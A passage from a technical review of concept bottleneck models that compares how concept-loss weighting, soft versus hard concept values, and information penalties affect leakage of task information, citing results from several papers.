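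The difference is probably mainly because the two losses often push the logits in the same direction on CUB. Every crow photograph has the same concept labels, and the label predictor learns weights that fit them. In the example above, the crow has black wings, so both losses raise the logit for that concept. It doesn't have a wedge-shaped tail, so both losses lower that logit. The concept loss needs little weight when the task loss is already pushing most units towards their labels. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), which describes a model for diagnosis from tissue images, similarly predicts that training will converge faster when the gradients from concept supervision align with the diagnostic objective.

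Two knee x-rays with the same grade can show different signs of disease. If a severe knee has no bone spurs, the task loss pushes the output of the "bone spurs" unit up, because spurs usually indicate severity, while the concept loss pushes it down. If λ, the weight of the concept loss, is too small, the task loss outweighs it and the output rises even though the knee has no spurs.

When the task loss and the concept loss push a concept's logit in the same direction, the rounded concept value stays correct, but leakage can still occur. If both losses raise the logit, they don't balance at any λ, and the logit keeps rising until the model is nearly certain of both the concept and the answer. The logit's size can then carry information about the species. The informal replication on CUB fits this explanation. When labels varied between photographs of the same species, replacing the predicted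 concepts with the true ones lowered the joint models' accuracy by about 55 points.

### What the number λ means

You can compare λ between papers only if you know how each one combines the concept losses. Koh and colleagues add them up, as does *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Koh and colleagues' λ of 0.01 on the sum of 112 concept losses equals a λ of 1.12 on the average, and their λ of 1 on the sum of the ten x-ray concept losses equals 10 on the average. When applied to the average, the two weights differ about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

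Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained their CUB models at λ = 1, which they call full concept supervision. They write the concept loss as a single term, and common software averages such a term over the concepts by default. If their software did this, the loss for each of the 112 concepts had a weight of 1/112, or about 0.009, almost the same as in Koh and colleagues' model.

The choice between summing and averaging the concept losses also matters when a developer changes the concept list. Doubling the number of concepts halves the weight of each existing concept's loss under an average but leaves it unchanged under a sum.

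Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the problem by rescaling the weight during training:

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda\, \frac{\overline{L_Y}}{\overline{L_C}}$$

The bars stand for running averages of the two losses. A constant factor in the concept loss cancels out, so summing and averaging give the same result, and λ = 1 makes the two terms contribute about equally to the total. Equal losses don't guarantee equal gradients, though. The effective weight also falls during training if the task loss shrinks faster than the concept loss.

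### Leakage as the weight changes

Parisini and colleagues ran the most careful sweeps of the concept-loss weight, λ. They trained models at six values from 0.01 to 10 on TabularToy and dSprites, and at seven values from 0.001 to 1 on 3dshapes, with five training runs per setting. Leakage, measured as CTL (extra information about the answer) and ICL (extra information about other concepts), fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero. It stayed higher for logits than for probabilities.

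In further runs, training often got worse once the weight λ exceeded about 10. On TabularToy, only three of the five runs passed 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models that pass probabilities rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues conclude that each type of model has its own range of suitable weights, with more leakage below that range and frequent training failures above it.

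The range varies a lot between datasets. In the matched pairs described earlier, a weight of 0.1 was enough to bring the intervention score to zero on 3dshapes, but a logit model on dSprites still scored 0.139 at a weight of 0.5.

The failures at high weights are a little surprising, because an infinite λ should give a sequential model, and sequential training works well. The cause is therefore probably the optimisation, not strong concept supervision itself. Sequential training avoids the problem by fitting the label predictor after the encoder has finished learning. If the higher weights in a sweep keep giving the best results, the developer should probably switch to sequential training instead of trying λ = 50.

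A higher λ also lowers task accuracy when concepts are missing. In Parisini and colleagues' models with incomplete concept sets, task accuracy at low weights was about as high as with the complete set, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. At high weights it fell, because the lost accuracy had depended on information that the named concepts didn't contain.

### Swapping encoders and label predictors at different weights

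Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used their swap test to measure the effect of λ. On CUB, swapping encoders and label predictors among five joint models trained at λ = 1 lowered accuracy by only about half a point. Accuracy depended more on the encoder than on its pairing with a label predictor. One weak encoder reached only 66% to 68% with any of the five label predictors.

They also tested whether the label predictors distinguished between concepts or only counted how many were present. When they gave a label predictor the true concept values but shuffled which value went to which input, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. This rules out counting, but the test can't detect leakage because it uses true concept values.

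Each picture in the sweep shows a single shape. Ten yes-or-no concepts describe the shape's form, colour, size and position, and the label is one of five classes based on form and colour. The table gives results for the ordinary joint models, in per cent.

| λ | Accuracy before a swap | After a swap | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
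| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

Task accuracy hardly changes, while every other measure falls sharply. The swapped accuracies at the two lower weights also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 24 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each model learns its own arrangement of the concept units and that a few pairs match by chance.

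However, concept accuracy alone is enough to reject these models. Each picture has exactly four of the ten concepts (one form, one colour, one size and one position), so an encoder that always output "absent" would be right 60% of the time. The models at λ = 0.1 and 0.01 were less accurate than that. A swap test would be most useful for models with high concept accuracy and hidden leakage, but every model in this study with high concept accuracy also passed the swap test. The study therefore doesn't show that a swap test can detect leakage that concept accuracy misses.

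The collapse is also much more severe than in Parisini and colleagues' 3dshapes models, which kept a concept accuracy of 1.000 at λ = 0.01. Averaging the loss over the concepts might explain part of this, since it would give each concept a tenth of the weight. Training time might matter too. Once a model classifies nearly every training image correctly, the task loss has almost no effect on further training, so a weak concept loss could slowly realign the units with their concepts if training continued.

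Comparing several encoders can also expose individual unreliable predictions. For one CUB photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five encoders gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, another dark species. The encoders' average concept accuracy of 95.7% does not reflect this disagreement.

### Reducing task pressure directly

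A developer can try to weaken $s_j$ instead of raising λ. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's version does this by averaging the task gradients from five label predictors.

Their reliability-aware training then continues from that model with an added penalty:

$$\eta \cdot \text{average of} \sum_k \omega_{ik} \left| \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}_{ik}} \right|, \qquad \omega_{ik} = (1 - r_k) + \beta\, U_{ik}$$

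The average runs over images *i* and label predictors. $r_k$ is the encoder's accuracy in detecting concept *k*, with present and absent cases weighted equally, and $U_{ik}$ measures how much the outputs of separately trained encoders differ for that concept in image *i*. η is 0.1 and β is 1. The absolute value is the size of the task pressure on the concept output, so the penalty reduces that pressure most where the concept is least reliable.

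These are the results on the coloured shapes, in per cent:

| Training | After a swap, λ = 0.01 | After a swap, λ = 0.1 | True concepts, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 20.5 | 26.1 | 33.8 |
| Five label predictors | 27.1 | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Reliability-aware | 29.5 | 50.5 | 55.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using five label predictors, and the penalty adds little to accuracy after a swap. At λ = 1, all three methods reach 100% on every measure in the table. Raising λ therefore worked far better than either remedy here and requires no extra training. On CUB, accuracy before a swap was 71.4% with five label predictors and 69.2% with the penalty, compared with 70.7% for ordinary joint training. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

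*TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses from 3D scans how brain tumours respond to treatment, penalises large weights in the layers that receive the concept values. The penalty is meant to stop image information from reaching the answer through a few large weights. It should lower $s_j$ for the most exposed concepts, because $s_j$ depends on differences between weights. But if the concept values are unbounded, the encoder could offset the penalty by making those values larger.

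#### A loss term for leakage

Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage directly by adding the square of each concept's CTL to the loss, without setting negative CTL values to zero first. They estimate the information with smooth density curves so that the loss has a gradient. They raise the weight of this penalty from 0 to its full value over training so that the encoder can learn the concepts first.

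They tested the term on news articles with images, using four categories and 195 concepts. It cut concepts-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. Separately, changing the label predictor so that each concept contributed through a learned curve instead of a straight line cut leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. This agrees with earlier evidence that an inflexible label predictor encourages leakage.

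A low CTL is weaker evidence when the model was trained to lower it, so the intervention results are more convincing. On the news data, the full method was the only one of four whose accuracy kept improving as true concept values replaced predicted ones. But on 15 CUB species with the larger of two image networks, the full method had a higher CTL than an independently trained model (0.045 compared with 0.025), although it was 13 points more accurate.

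The squared loss also penalises a unit that carries too little information about the answer, as a unit that detects its concept poorly may do. But the loss compares only amounts of information, so the encoder could make up the shortfall with any information about the answer, even information unrelated to the concept. The ordinary concept loss is still needed to prevent this.

### Giving each concept its own weight

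A single λ doesn't protect all concepts equally. Suppose three concepts are present, λ is 0.5, and the task loss pushes their logits down with strengths of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. Their balance points are then 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98. Parisini and colleagues also found uneven leakage in practice. They compared two dSprites models trained with different weights, and one concept leaked about equally in both, while others leaked much more in one than in the other.

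Moreau and colleagues found that poorly detected concepts had significantly higher CTL than the rest in a joint model at λ = 1. They infer that better detection should reduce leakage. But task pressure could also explain the correlation, because when it moves a unit away from its label, it raises both the unit's leakage and its concept error.

Most existing schemes for weighting concepts address rare labels instead. Koh and colleagues gave every CUB concept the same overall weight, but adjusted each concept's loss for the imbalance between its present and absent labels, which averages about 1 to 9. *MCM* (2025), a method for learning concepts from partly hidden images, weights each concept's error inversely to how often that concept value occurs in the batch. *DF-CBM* (2026), a bottleneck model for detecting manipulated faces, multiplies the loss on present labels by the ratio of absent to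 present labels. It also reduces the weight of "absent" labels on fake images, because those labels are less reliable.

Weighting by rarity stops an encoder from marking a rare concept absent everywhere, and it helps present labels to withstand task pressure. But it also changes the meaning of the output. If present labels count *r* times as much as absent ones, and the concept's true probability is *q*, the concept loss is lowest at

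$$\frac{rq}{rq + 1 - q}$$

With *r* = 9, a concept present in 10% of similar images gets an output of 0.5. This output would badly mislead users who read it as a probability, so the outputs need recalibrating after training.

None of these schemes sets a concept's weight according to the task pressure on it. Under the balance formula, however, a concept with four times the pressure needs four times the weight to settle at the same probability. A developer could therefore raise the weights of the concepts with the highest CTL and retrain, though this is an extrapolation from the formula and not an established method.

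Noisy labels limit how much a larger concept weight can help. If 10% of the labels for a concept are wrong at random, the concept loss favours an output of 0.9 even when the concept is certainly present, and a larger weight only pushes the output closer to 0.9. Park, Mun and colleagues found that, under label noise, a subset of concepts lost far more accuracy than average and accounted for most of the loss in performance. A concept that is predicted poorly may therefore need better labels rather than a higher weight.

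A different concept loss may also help. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models on the concepts alone, with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3. The noise changed the gradient of its preference-based loss less than it changed the gradient of cross-entropy, especially early in training.

### Methods for conflicting gradients

Researchers who train networks on several tasks have studied similar conflicts. *CORD* (2026), which combines two learning signals for AI agents, gives a definition that also fits joint bottleneck training. Let *u* be the gradient of the task loss and *v* the gradient of the concept loss times λ, both taken over all the encoder's weights. A small step of size η against their sum changes the task loss by about

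$$-\eta\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 + u \cdot v)$$

The gradients of the two losses, $u$ and $v$, conflict when $u \cdot v$ is negative, because each loss then falls more slowly than it would if trained alone. *CORD* keeps one gradient intact and removes the part of the other that opposes it. In a bottleneck model, the developer could choose to keep the concept gradient intact.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes older methods, including PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. According to the paper, these methods ignore the original weighted objective and could settle at any point where neither loss can improve without worsening the other. In a bottleneck model, λ would then no longer determine the compromise between answers and concepts.

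Few papers on concept bottleneck models seem to use these methods, and there are reasons to expect only modest benefits from them. They compare gradients over the whole encoder, so agreement on a hundred concepts can hide a conflict on one. Leakage can also occur without a conflict. On CUB, the task loss can push a concept's logit in the direction its label requires while also adding information about the species to it.

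### A procedure for choosing λ

Koh and colleagues' selection rule, the best task accuracy among models with high concept accuracy, is risky because leakage can raise task accuracy without lowering concept accuracy. *ConceptM3oE* treats its concept terms as a relaxed form of a constraint, in which training minimises the task loss while keeping the concept loss below a limit. This is a useful way to understand λ, but a limit on concept loss has the same blind spot. The choice of λ should therefore include tests of leakage:

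1. Record whether the concept loss is a sum or an average, and any weights for rare labels. Keep these fixed during the sweep.
2. Train a sequential model and an unrestricted network for comparison, since they represent the two extremes of λ.
3. Train joint models at weights from about 0.01 to 10, each roughly three times the last, with several runs per weight. Extend the range if leakage is still falling at the top or already flat at the bottom.
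4. On validation data, measure task accuracy and the accuracy of every concept. Measure task accuracy again after replacing the concept outputs with their own rounded values, and then with the true values. Compute CTL and ICL for each concept as well as on average.
5. Find the weights at which leakage has stopped falling and repeated runs still agree. Among these, choose the one with the best task accuracy.
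6. Inspect the concepts with the most leakage or the lowest accuracy. Check their labels before giving them more weight, and repeat the measurements after any change.
7. Compare the chosen model with the sequential one. If it is no more accurate, use the sequential model. If it is more accurate but still leaks too much, look for missing concepts, a label predictor that is too simple, or a form of concept value that carries more than it needs to, because a higher λ is unlikely to fix any of these.

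## Choosing between probabilities, logits and binary concept values

The concept weight limits how far the task loss can move a concept unit. Whatever the weight, the form of the unit's output also limits what information the unit can carry. An encoder can pass on each concept as a probability, an unbounded logit, or a 0 or 1.

### Why a graded value carries more than its concept

A unit that outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the image's features $x$, with learned weights $w$ and bias $b$. The sum $w \cdot x + b$ is proportional to the image's signed distance from the boundary where the probability is 0.5. Rounding the probability to 0 or 1 keeps only the sign. The unrounded probability also keeps the distance, which depends on every feature with a nonzero weight, and some of those features may help predict the answer.

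None of this requires the task loss, because an encoder trained only on concept labels still places each image at some distance from the boundary. When Mahinpei and colleagues applied their unit for the concept "four" to images of other digits, its outputs largely preserved the order of the images along the direction in which they vary most (correlation −0.72). Position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

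Their three-concept experiment is simple enough to plot. Each example has two input features, and three mutually exclusive concepts cover 300 examples each. About 60% of the examples have a positive label, but the boundary between positive and negative labels cuts across the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained similar networks to predict the label from different inputs:

| Input to the label predictor | Accuracy |
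|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Sigmoid concept outputs, sequential training | 89.5% |
| Unbounded concept outputs, sequential training | 95.9% |
| The two features themselves | 99.3% |

The extra 21 points come from information about the input that the unbounded outputs carry beyond the concepts. Accurate concept predictions can't explain the gain, because the encoder picks the right concept only 87.0% of the time. Exactly one concept is true for each example, so the three target values always sum to 1, and the encoder's outputs lie close to a plane. A point on a plane has two coordinates, the same number as the original input, so the encoder can pass on nearly all of the input and distorts it only slightly. True concepts show only which of the three groups an example belongs to, while the graded outputs also show where in the group it lies, and the label predictor can use that position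 to reconstruct the label boundary.

Sigmoid outputs bend the plane more, which makes the boundary harder to learn. Changing the output function changed the score by 6 points, so Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a high score from concept outputs is not evidence that the concepts themselves explain the label.

Real images have far more than two features, but more concepts also provide more distances. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit images with random flat boundaries and recording which side each image fell on. They then predicted odd or even:

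| Random concepts | Accuracy from binary values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. The advantage of probabilities over binary values grows from 3 points to 14 as the concept list gets longer, so soft values are riskier with a long list. Accuracy with binary values is also well above chance, so hard values may not remove this risk entirely.

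### Probabilities and logits

The sigmoid is one-to-one, so in principle a logit and its probability carry the same information, but a label predictor can use it more easily in one form than the other. Logits of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997. The output of a linear layer with a weight of 1 differs by 4 between the two logits, but by only 0.018 between the two probabilities. The sigmoid also multiplies the task gradient by σ(1 − σ), which is only about 0.018 at a logit of 4 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8. In joint training, the task loss therefore does little to push information into probabilities near 0 or 1, but that range remains fully usable when the predictor receives logits.

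This probably explains why Parisini and colleagues found higher minimum leakage for logits than for probabilities, and why raising λ helped logit models less. At low concept weights, logits and probabilities leaked about equally. They recommend logits only for continuous concepts, because logits are more expressive than a yes-or-no concept requires.

Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid also makes optimisation harder. This would explain why their joint CUB model was 2.5 points less accurate with probabilities than with logits, although the version with probabilities responded better to interventions. Part of the drop in accuracy could instead have come from the sigmoid suppressing leakage, and their results can't separate the two explanations.

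Logits also make interventions awkward, because the logit that matches a probability of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues instead entered the 95th percentile of the unit's training logits to mark a concept as present, and the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that such rules ignore how the logits of present and absent concepts vary. For example, if fewer than 5% of the training images have a concept, the 95th percentile falls among images without it even if the unit ranks every image correctly, so marking the concept as present enters a value typical of absence. The rarest CUB concepts, which hold for 10 of the 200 species, are at that limit. Taking the percentile only among images that have the concept would avoid this.

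### Turning a probability into a 0 or 1

The simplest hard model rounds each concept probability to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5, and passes these binary values to the task predictor. Rounding removes the distance from the threshold, but it also removes any sign of uncertainty, so a concept with a probability of 0.51 affects the task prediction as much as one with 0.99.

Averaging over possible concept values keeps the doubt. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the label predictor on true binary values and then compute

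$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c)$$

where the sum runs over every combination of concept values. Suppose that bone spurs have a probability of 0.7, and that the label predictor gives "severe" 0.9 with spurs and 0.2 without. Rounding gives 0.9, and averaging gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With 112 concepts there are far too many combinations to list, so Havasi and colleagues draw 200 samples from the concept probabilities and average the answers.

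The label predictor now receives only zeros and ones, but its average output still depends on the concept probabilities, and joint training could exploit this. In the two-coin example, suppose the concept unit outputs 0.9 when the first coin is heads, 0.3 for tails then heads, and 0.1 for two tails. Suppose also that the label predictor gives "yes" a probability of 1 when the concept value is 1, and 0.4 when it is 0. The averages are 0.94, 0.58 and 0.46, so answering "yes" above 0.5 is always correct, and information about the second coin leaks through again. Havasi and colleagues' hard models avoid this because the two parts are trained separately. A label predictor trained on the true concept values gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 when the first coin is tails. The averages become 0.95, 0.65 and 0.55, so the answer is always "yes" and accuracy stays at the 75% that the concept supports.

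#### Gradients through a binary value

Joint training of a hard model has another difficulty. A tiny change in the encoder's weights almost never changes a rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and the task loss can't train the encoder. One solution is the REINFORCE estimator, which Havasi and colleagues use for extra unnamed binary units. It samples a binary value $v$ and weights the gradient of that value's log probability by how well the answer turned out:

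$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[p(y \mid v)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(y \mid v)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose a unit outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0. The gradient of the log probability of a sampled value $v$ with respect to the unit's logit is $v - 0.3$. Each sample estimates the training gradient by multiplying this by the probability of the true answer, so a 1 gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and a 0 gives 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15. The average over many samples is 0.3 × 0.63 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.084, which equals the true gradient, but neither single-sample estimate is close to it, so training with many binary units is noisy.

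The straight-through estimator, a common alternative, computes the answer from the binary value but updates the encoder using the gradient of the underlying probability. The updates are steadier but no longer correct on average. With either method, the task loss can still push a probability across 0.5, changing which images count as having the concept.

### What binary values cost

Parisini and colleagues compared hard models with soft models that had a high concept weight. The table gives task accuracy as soft / hard.

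| Dataset | Complete concepts | A third of concepts removed | Linear predictor, non-linear task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.988 / 0.990 | 0.799 / 0.787 | 0.776 / 0.713 |
| dSprites | 0.935 / 0.944 | 0.682 / 0.701 | 0.983 / 0.928 |
| 3dshapes | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.675 / 0.653 | 0.998 / 0.854 |

Hard concept values give essentially the same task accuracy as soft ones when the concept set is complete and the label predictor is suitable. They are clearly less accurate only when the label predictor can't combine the concepts, which a better predictor would fix. The small difference in accuracy when concepts are missing is a little misleading, because strong concept supervision had already stopped these soft models from recovering much of the missing information.

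Using hard concepts instead of soft ones lowers accuracy more on photographs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that, with joint training, class accuracy was 70.8% for a soft model and 65.0% for a hard one on CUB, and 87.6% and 85.3% on AwA2. With independent training, soft and hard models were within 2 points on both datasets.

Havasi and colleagues compared the forms on CUB and on hospital records. In the hospital task, the model predicts an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", that they defined from patients' vital signs. Their concept accuracy counts an example as correct only if every concept is correct, which is stricter than usual. The table gives percentages. The autoregressive model is a hard model described below.

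| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | CUB: all concepts right | CUB: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

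The soft joint model at λ = 0.01 predicts the right species 82% of the time but almost never predicts all 112 concepts correctly, so its label predictor must be robust to concept errors or use information beyond the concepts. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concept values, the soft sequential and joint models got worse, while the hard models improved.

The CUB models differ in more than the form of their concept values, though. The soft models had a linear label predictor and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training images), while the plain hard model had a two-layer predictor and trained for 150. An independently trained encoder doesn't depend on the form of the concept values, so the rise in concept accuracy from 48.1% to 68.0% probably comes mostly from the longer training. The hospital models all trained for 20 epochs, and the soft independent and hard models have the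 same concept accuracy. The hard model's score accuracy is 1.4 points below that of the best soft models.

A developer can measure how much rounding reduces task accuracy by freezing the encoder and training two label predictors, one on its probabilities and one on the rounded values. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a large gap in accuracy may mean the concepts are irrelevant to the task, or that experts should split them into finer ones.

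### Modelling how concepts depend on each other

Hard models lose some accuracy because they predict each concept separately. Suppose an unclear photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. If a hard model samples the two independently, half of its samples will have both fur and scales, or neither, and the label predictor was never trained on such an animal. A soft model's label predictor can learn which labels usually go with a pair of 0.5s.

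Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, and each prediction also uses the values already chosen:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Each concept has its own small network, which receives the image features and the values of the earlier concepts. For example, if the sampled value for fur is 1, the probability of scales drops to nearly 0.

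Interventions need more care in this design. If a user corrects the second concept, later concepts adjust automatically, but the model has already sampled the first one without knowing about the correction. Havasi and colleagues therefore weight each sample by the probability that the model would have given to the corrected values:

$$w = \prod_{k \in I} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Here $I$ is the set of corrected concepts. If the user marks scales as present, samples with fur get a weight near 0 and those without fur get a weight near 1, so the correction also changes the earlier concept, fur.

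On the hospital records, the autoregressive model gained 2.3 points in concept accuracy and 1.9 in score accuracy over the plain hard model, and it also slightly beat every soft model. The gains on CUB were larger for concepts, at 13.4 points, but CUB exaggerates them, because a few of its cleaned labels can nearly determine the rest. The model got all the concepts right on 81.4% of images and the species right on 81.7%, which is what one would expect if it took the species shortcut. (It also trained for 200 epochs, against 150 for the plain hard model.)

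Predicting concepts in sequence is slow. On the hospital records, an epoch took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model. The gap was smaller on CUB, at 83 seconds compared with 51, because the image network takes up more of the computation there.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the sequence with a single joint distribution. For each image, the encoder outputs a multivariate normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair. The model samples logits from it and turns them into binary values for the label predictor. When a correction fixes one logit at $\eta_1$, the standard formula for a normal distribution moves the mean of another:

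$$\mu_2' = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1 - \mu_1)$$

Suppose the logits for "black wings" and "black back" have means of −1 and −0.5, the wing logit has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. If a user marks the wings as black and the model sets that logit to 3, it has risen by 4 from its mean, so the mean for the back rises to −0.5 + (3/4) × 4 = 2.5. The probability of a black back, computed at the mean logit, goes from 38% to 92% without the user correcting that concept too. The normal distribution can express only linear dependence between logits, but the paper argues that it is less prone to overfitting than the autoregressive alternative and needs less computation for long concept lists.

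Almudévar and colleagues tested autoregressive and stochastic models with incomplete concept sets, including 12 of CUB's 27 attribute groups and 20 of AwA2's 85 concepts. On CUB, accuracy was 77.6% for an ordinary joint model, 75.5% for the autoregressive model and 73.5% for the stochastic one. On AwA2, the three reached 91.1%, 89.9% and 91.8%. Concept accuracy hardly differed, at 96% to 97% on CUB and about 98% on AwA2. Modelling dependence between concepts therefore helps mainly by making each correction more effective. The choice of which concept to correct also matters. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which halving the task error took 12 corrections on average when users started with the concepts whose probabilities were nearest 0.5, and 43 when they chose at random. Showing users the probabilities is therefore useful even if the label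 predictor gets only zeros and ones.

### Penalising the extra information

Another approach keeps graded values but penalizes any information they carry beyond the concept. Forcing the concept outputs to be uncorrelated isn't enough to remove this information, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other in other ways. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which decorrelates the outputs, and could still predict every concept from every output dimension.

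Almudévar and colleagues penalise the extra information itself, $I(z_j; X \mid c_j)$, which is what unit $j$'s output $z_j$ reveals about the input once its true concept value is known. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds random noise to each output and trains by minimising

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

The last term compares the output's distribution for one image with a fixed distribution for its concept value. For a yes-or-no concept, both are normal distributions with a variance of 1, and the fixed one is centred at +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If the encoder's output before noise is $m_j$, the penalty for a present concept is $(m_j - 3)^2/2$. An ordinary concept loss is almost as low for a logit of 4 as for a logit of 8, but this term pulls the output for every present concept towards the same value.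 If the encoder shifted the output half a unit either way to carry extra information, it would add a penalty of 0.125 each time, and the noise would hide most of the signal, leaving at most 0.16 bits. The term also makes interventions simple, because a concept can be set to +3 or −3, which are the label predictor's usual inputs for "present" and "absent".

Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left out information that the task needs, then measured how much the outputs reduced uncertainty about the omitted factors, beyond what the true concepts reveal. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm holding an object, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and the CUB models used the 12 attribute groups. The table gives this reduction and the task accuracy, in per cent.

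| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Autoregressive | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the two sets of simple images, a high γ removes the omitted factors completely, and accuracy falls to about what hard concept values allow. The autoregressive model's first number is high because Almudévar and colleagues measured the encoder's outputs before the step that makes them binary. The model's low accuracy shows that little of the extra information got past that step. On photographs, the penalty did much less. The reduction on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the change on CUB is about as large as the variation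 between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on varied images.

The Shapes3D result at low γ also shows a weakness of the measure. The outputs contain almost no information about the omitted factors, floor and wall colour, yet the model still predicts the shape correctly every time, although the concepts support only about 30% accuracy. The units must therefore encode the shape itself. When tuning γ, it is useful to also compare task accuracy with the reference accuracy on true concepts.

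A moderate penalty may still be worthwhile when users make corrections. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the minimal models with low or medium γ gained the most when users corrected only some concepts. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary model's error. On AwA2, the methods performed almost equally well.

#### Limiting all information about the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises a broader quantity. It places a layer of features, $Z$, between the image and the concepts, and maximises

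$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

where $C$ stands for the concept outputs. The first two terms become the usual concept and task losses. One version of the method estimates the third term directly, and the other approximates it through entropies.

The third term has a drawback. Writing $\hat{c}$ for the outputs and $c$ for the true values, the information about the input splits into two parts:

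$$I(X; \hat{c}) = I(c; \hat{c}) + I(X; \hat{c} \mid c)$$

Only the second part is extra. The first part is the concept itself, so the penalty also discourages learning the concept, and the concept loss has to offset that effect. Almudévar and colleagues penalize only the second part.

The reported results are still good. The table compares models with and without the version that estimates the term directly, at β = 0.5. The oracle impurity score is for CUB and ranges from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

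| Model | CUB accuracy | AwA2 accuracy | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 3.90 → 2.72 |

On aPY, a third set of object photographs, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, almost matching an unrestricted network.

It is less clear that compression causes these gains. The paper tried six values of β and found no conclusive pattern. It also found that ordinary models compressed the input more than their penalised counterparts, which it attributes to ordinary models discarding useful information too. The penalised models also have a probabilistic feature layer that the originals lack, which could account for part of the improvement. The intervention results are hard to reconcile with the steady improvement the paper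 describes. Average CUB accuracy over the intervention curve rises from 54.4% to 64.6% with the penalty, but both averages are below the 70.8% and 72.6% that the same kinds of model reach with no corrections. The impurity score also has known problems, since it can be high for models that don't leak.

### What a binary value does not guarantee

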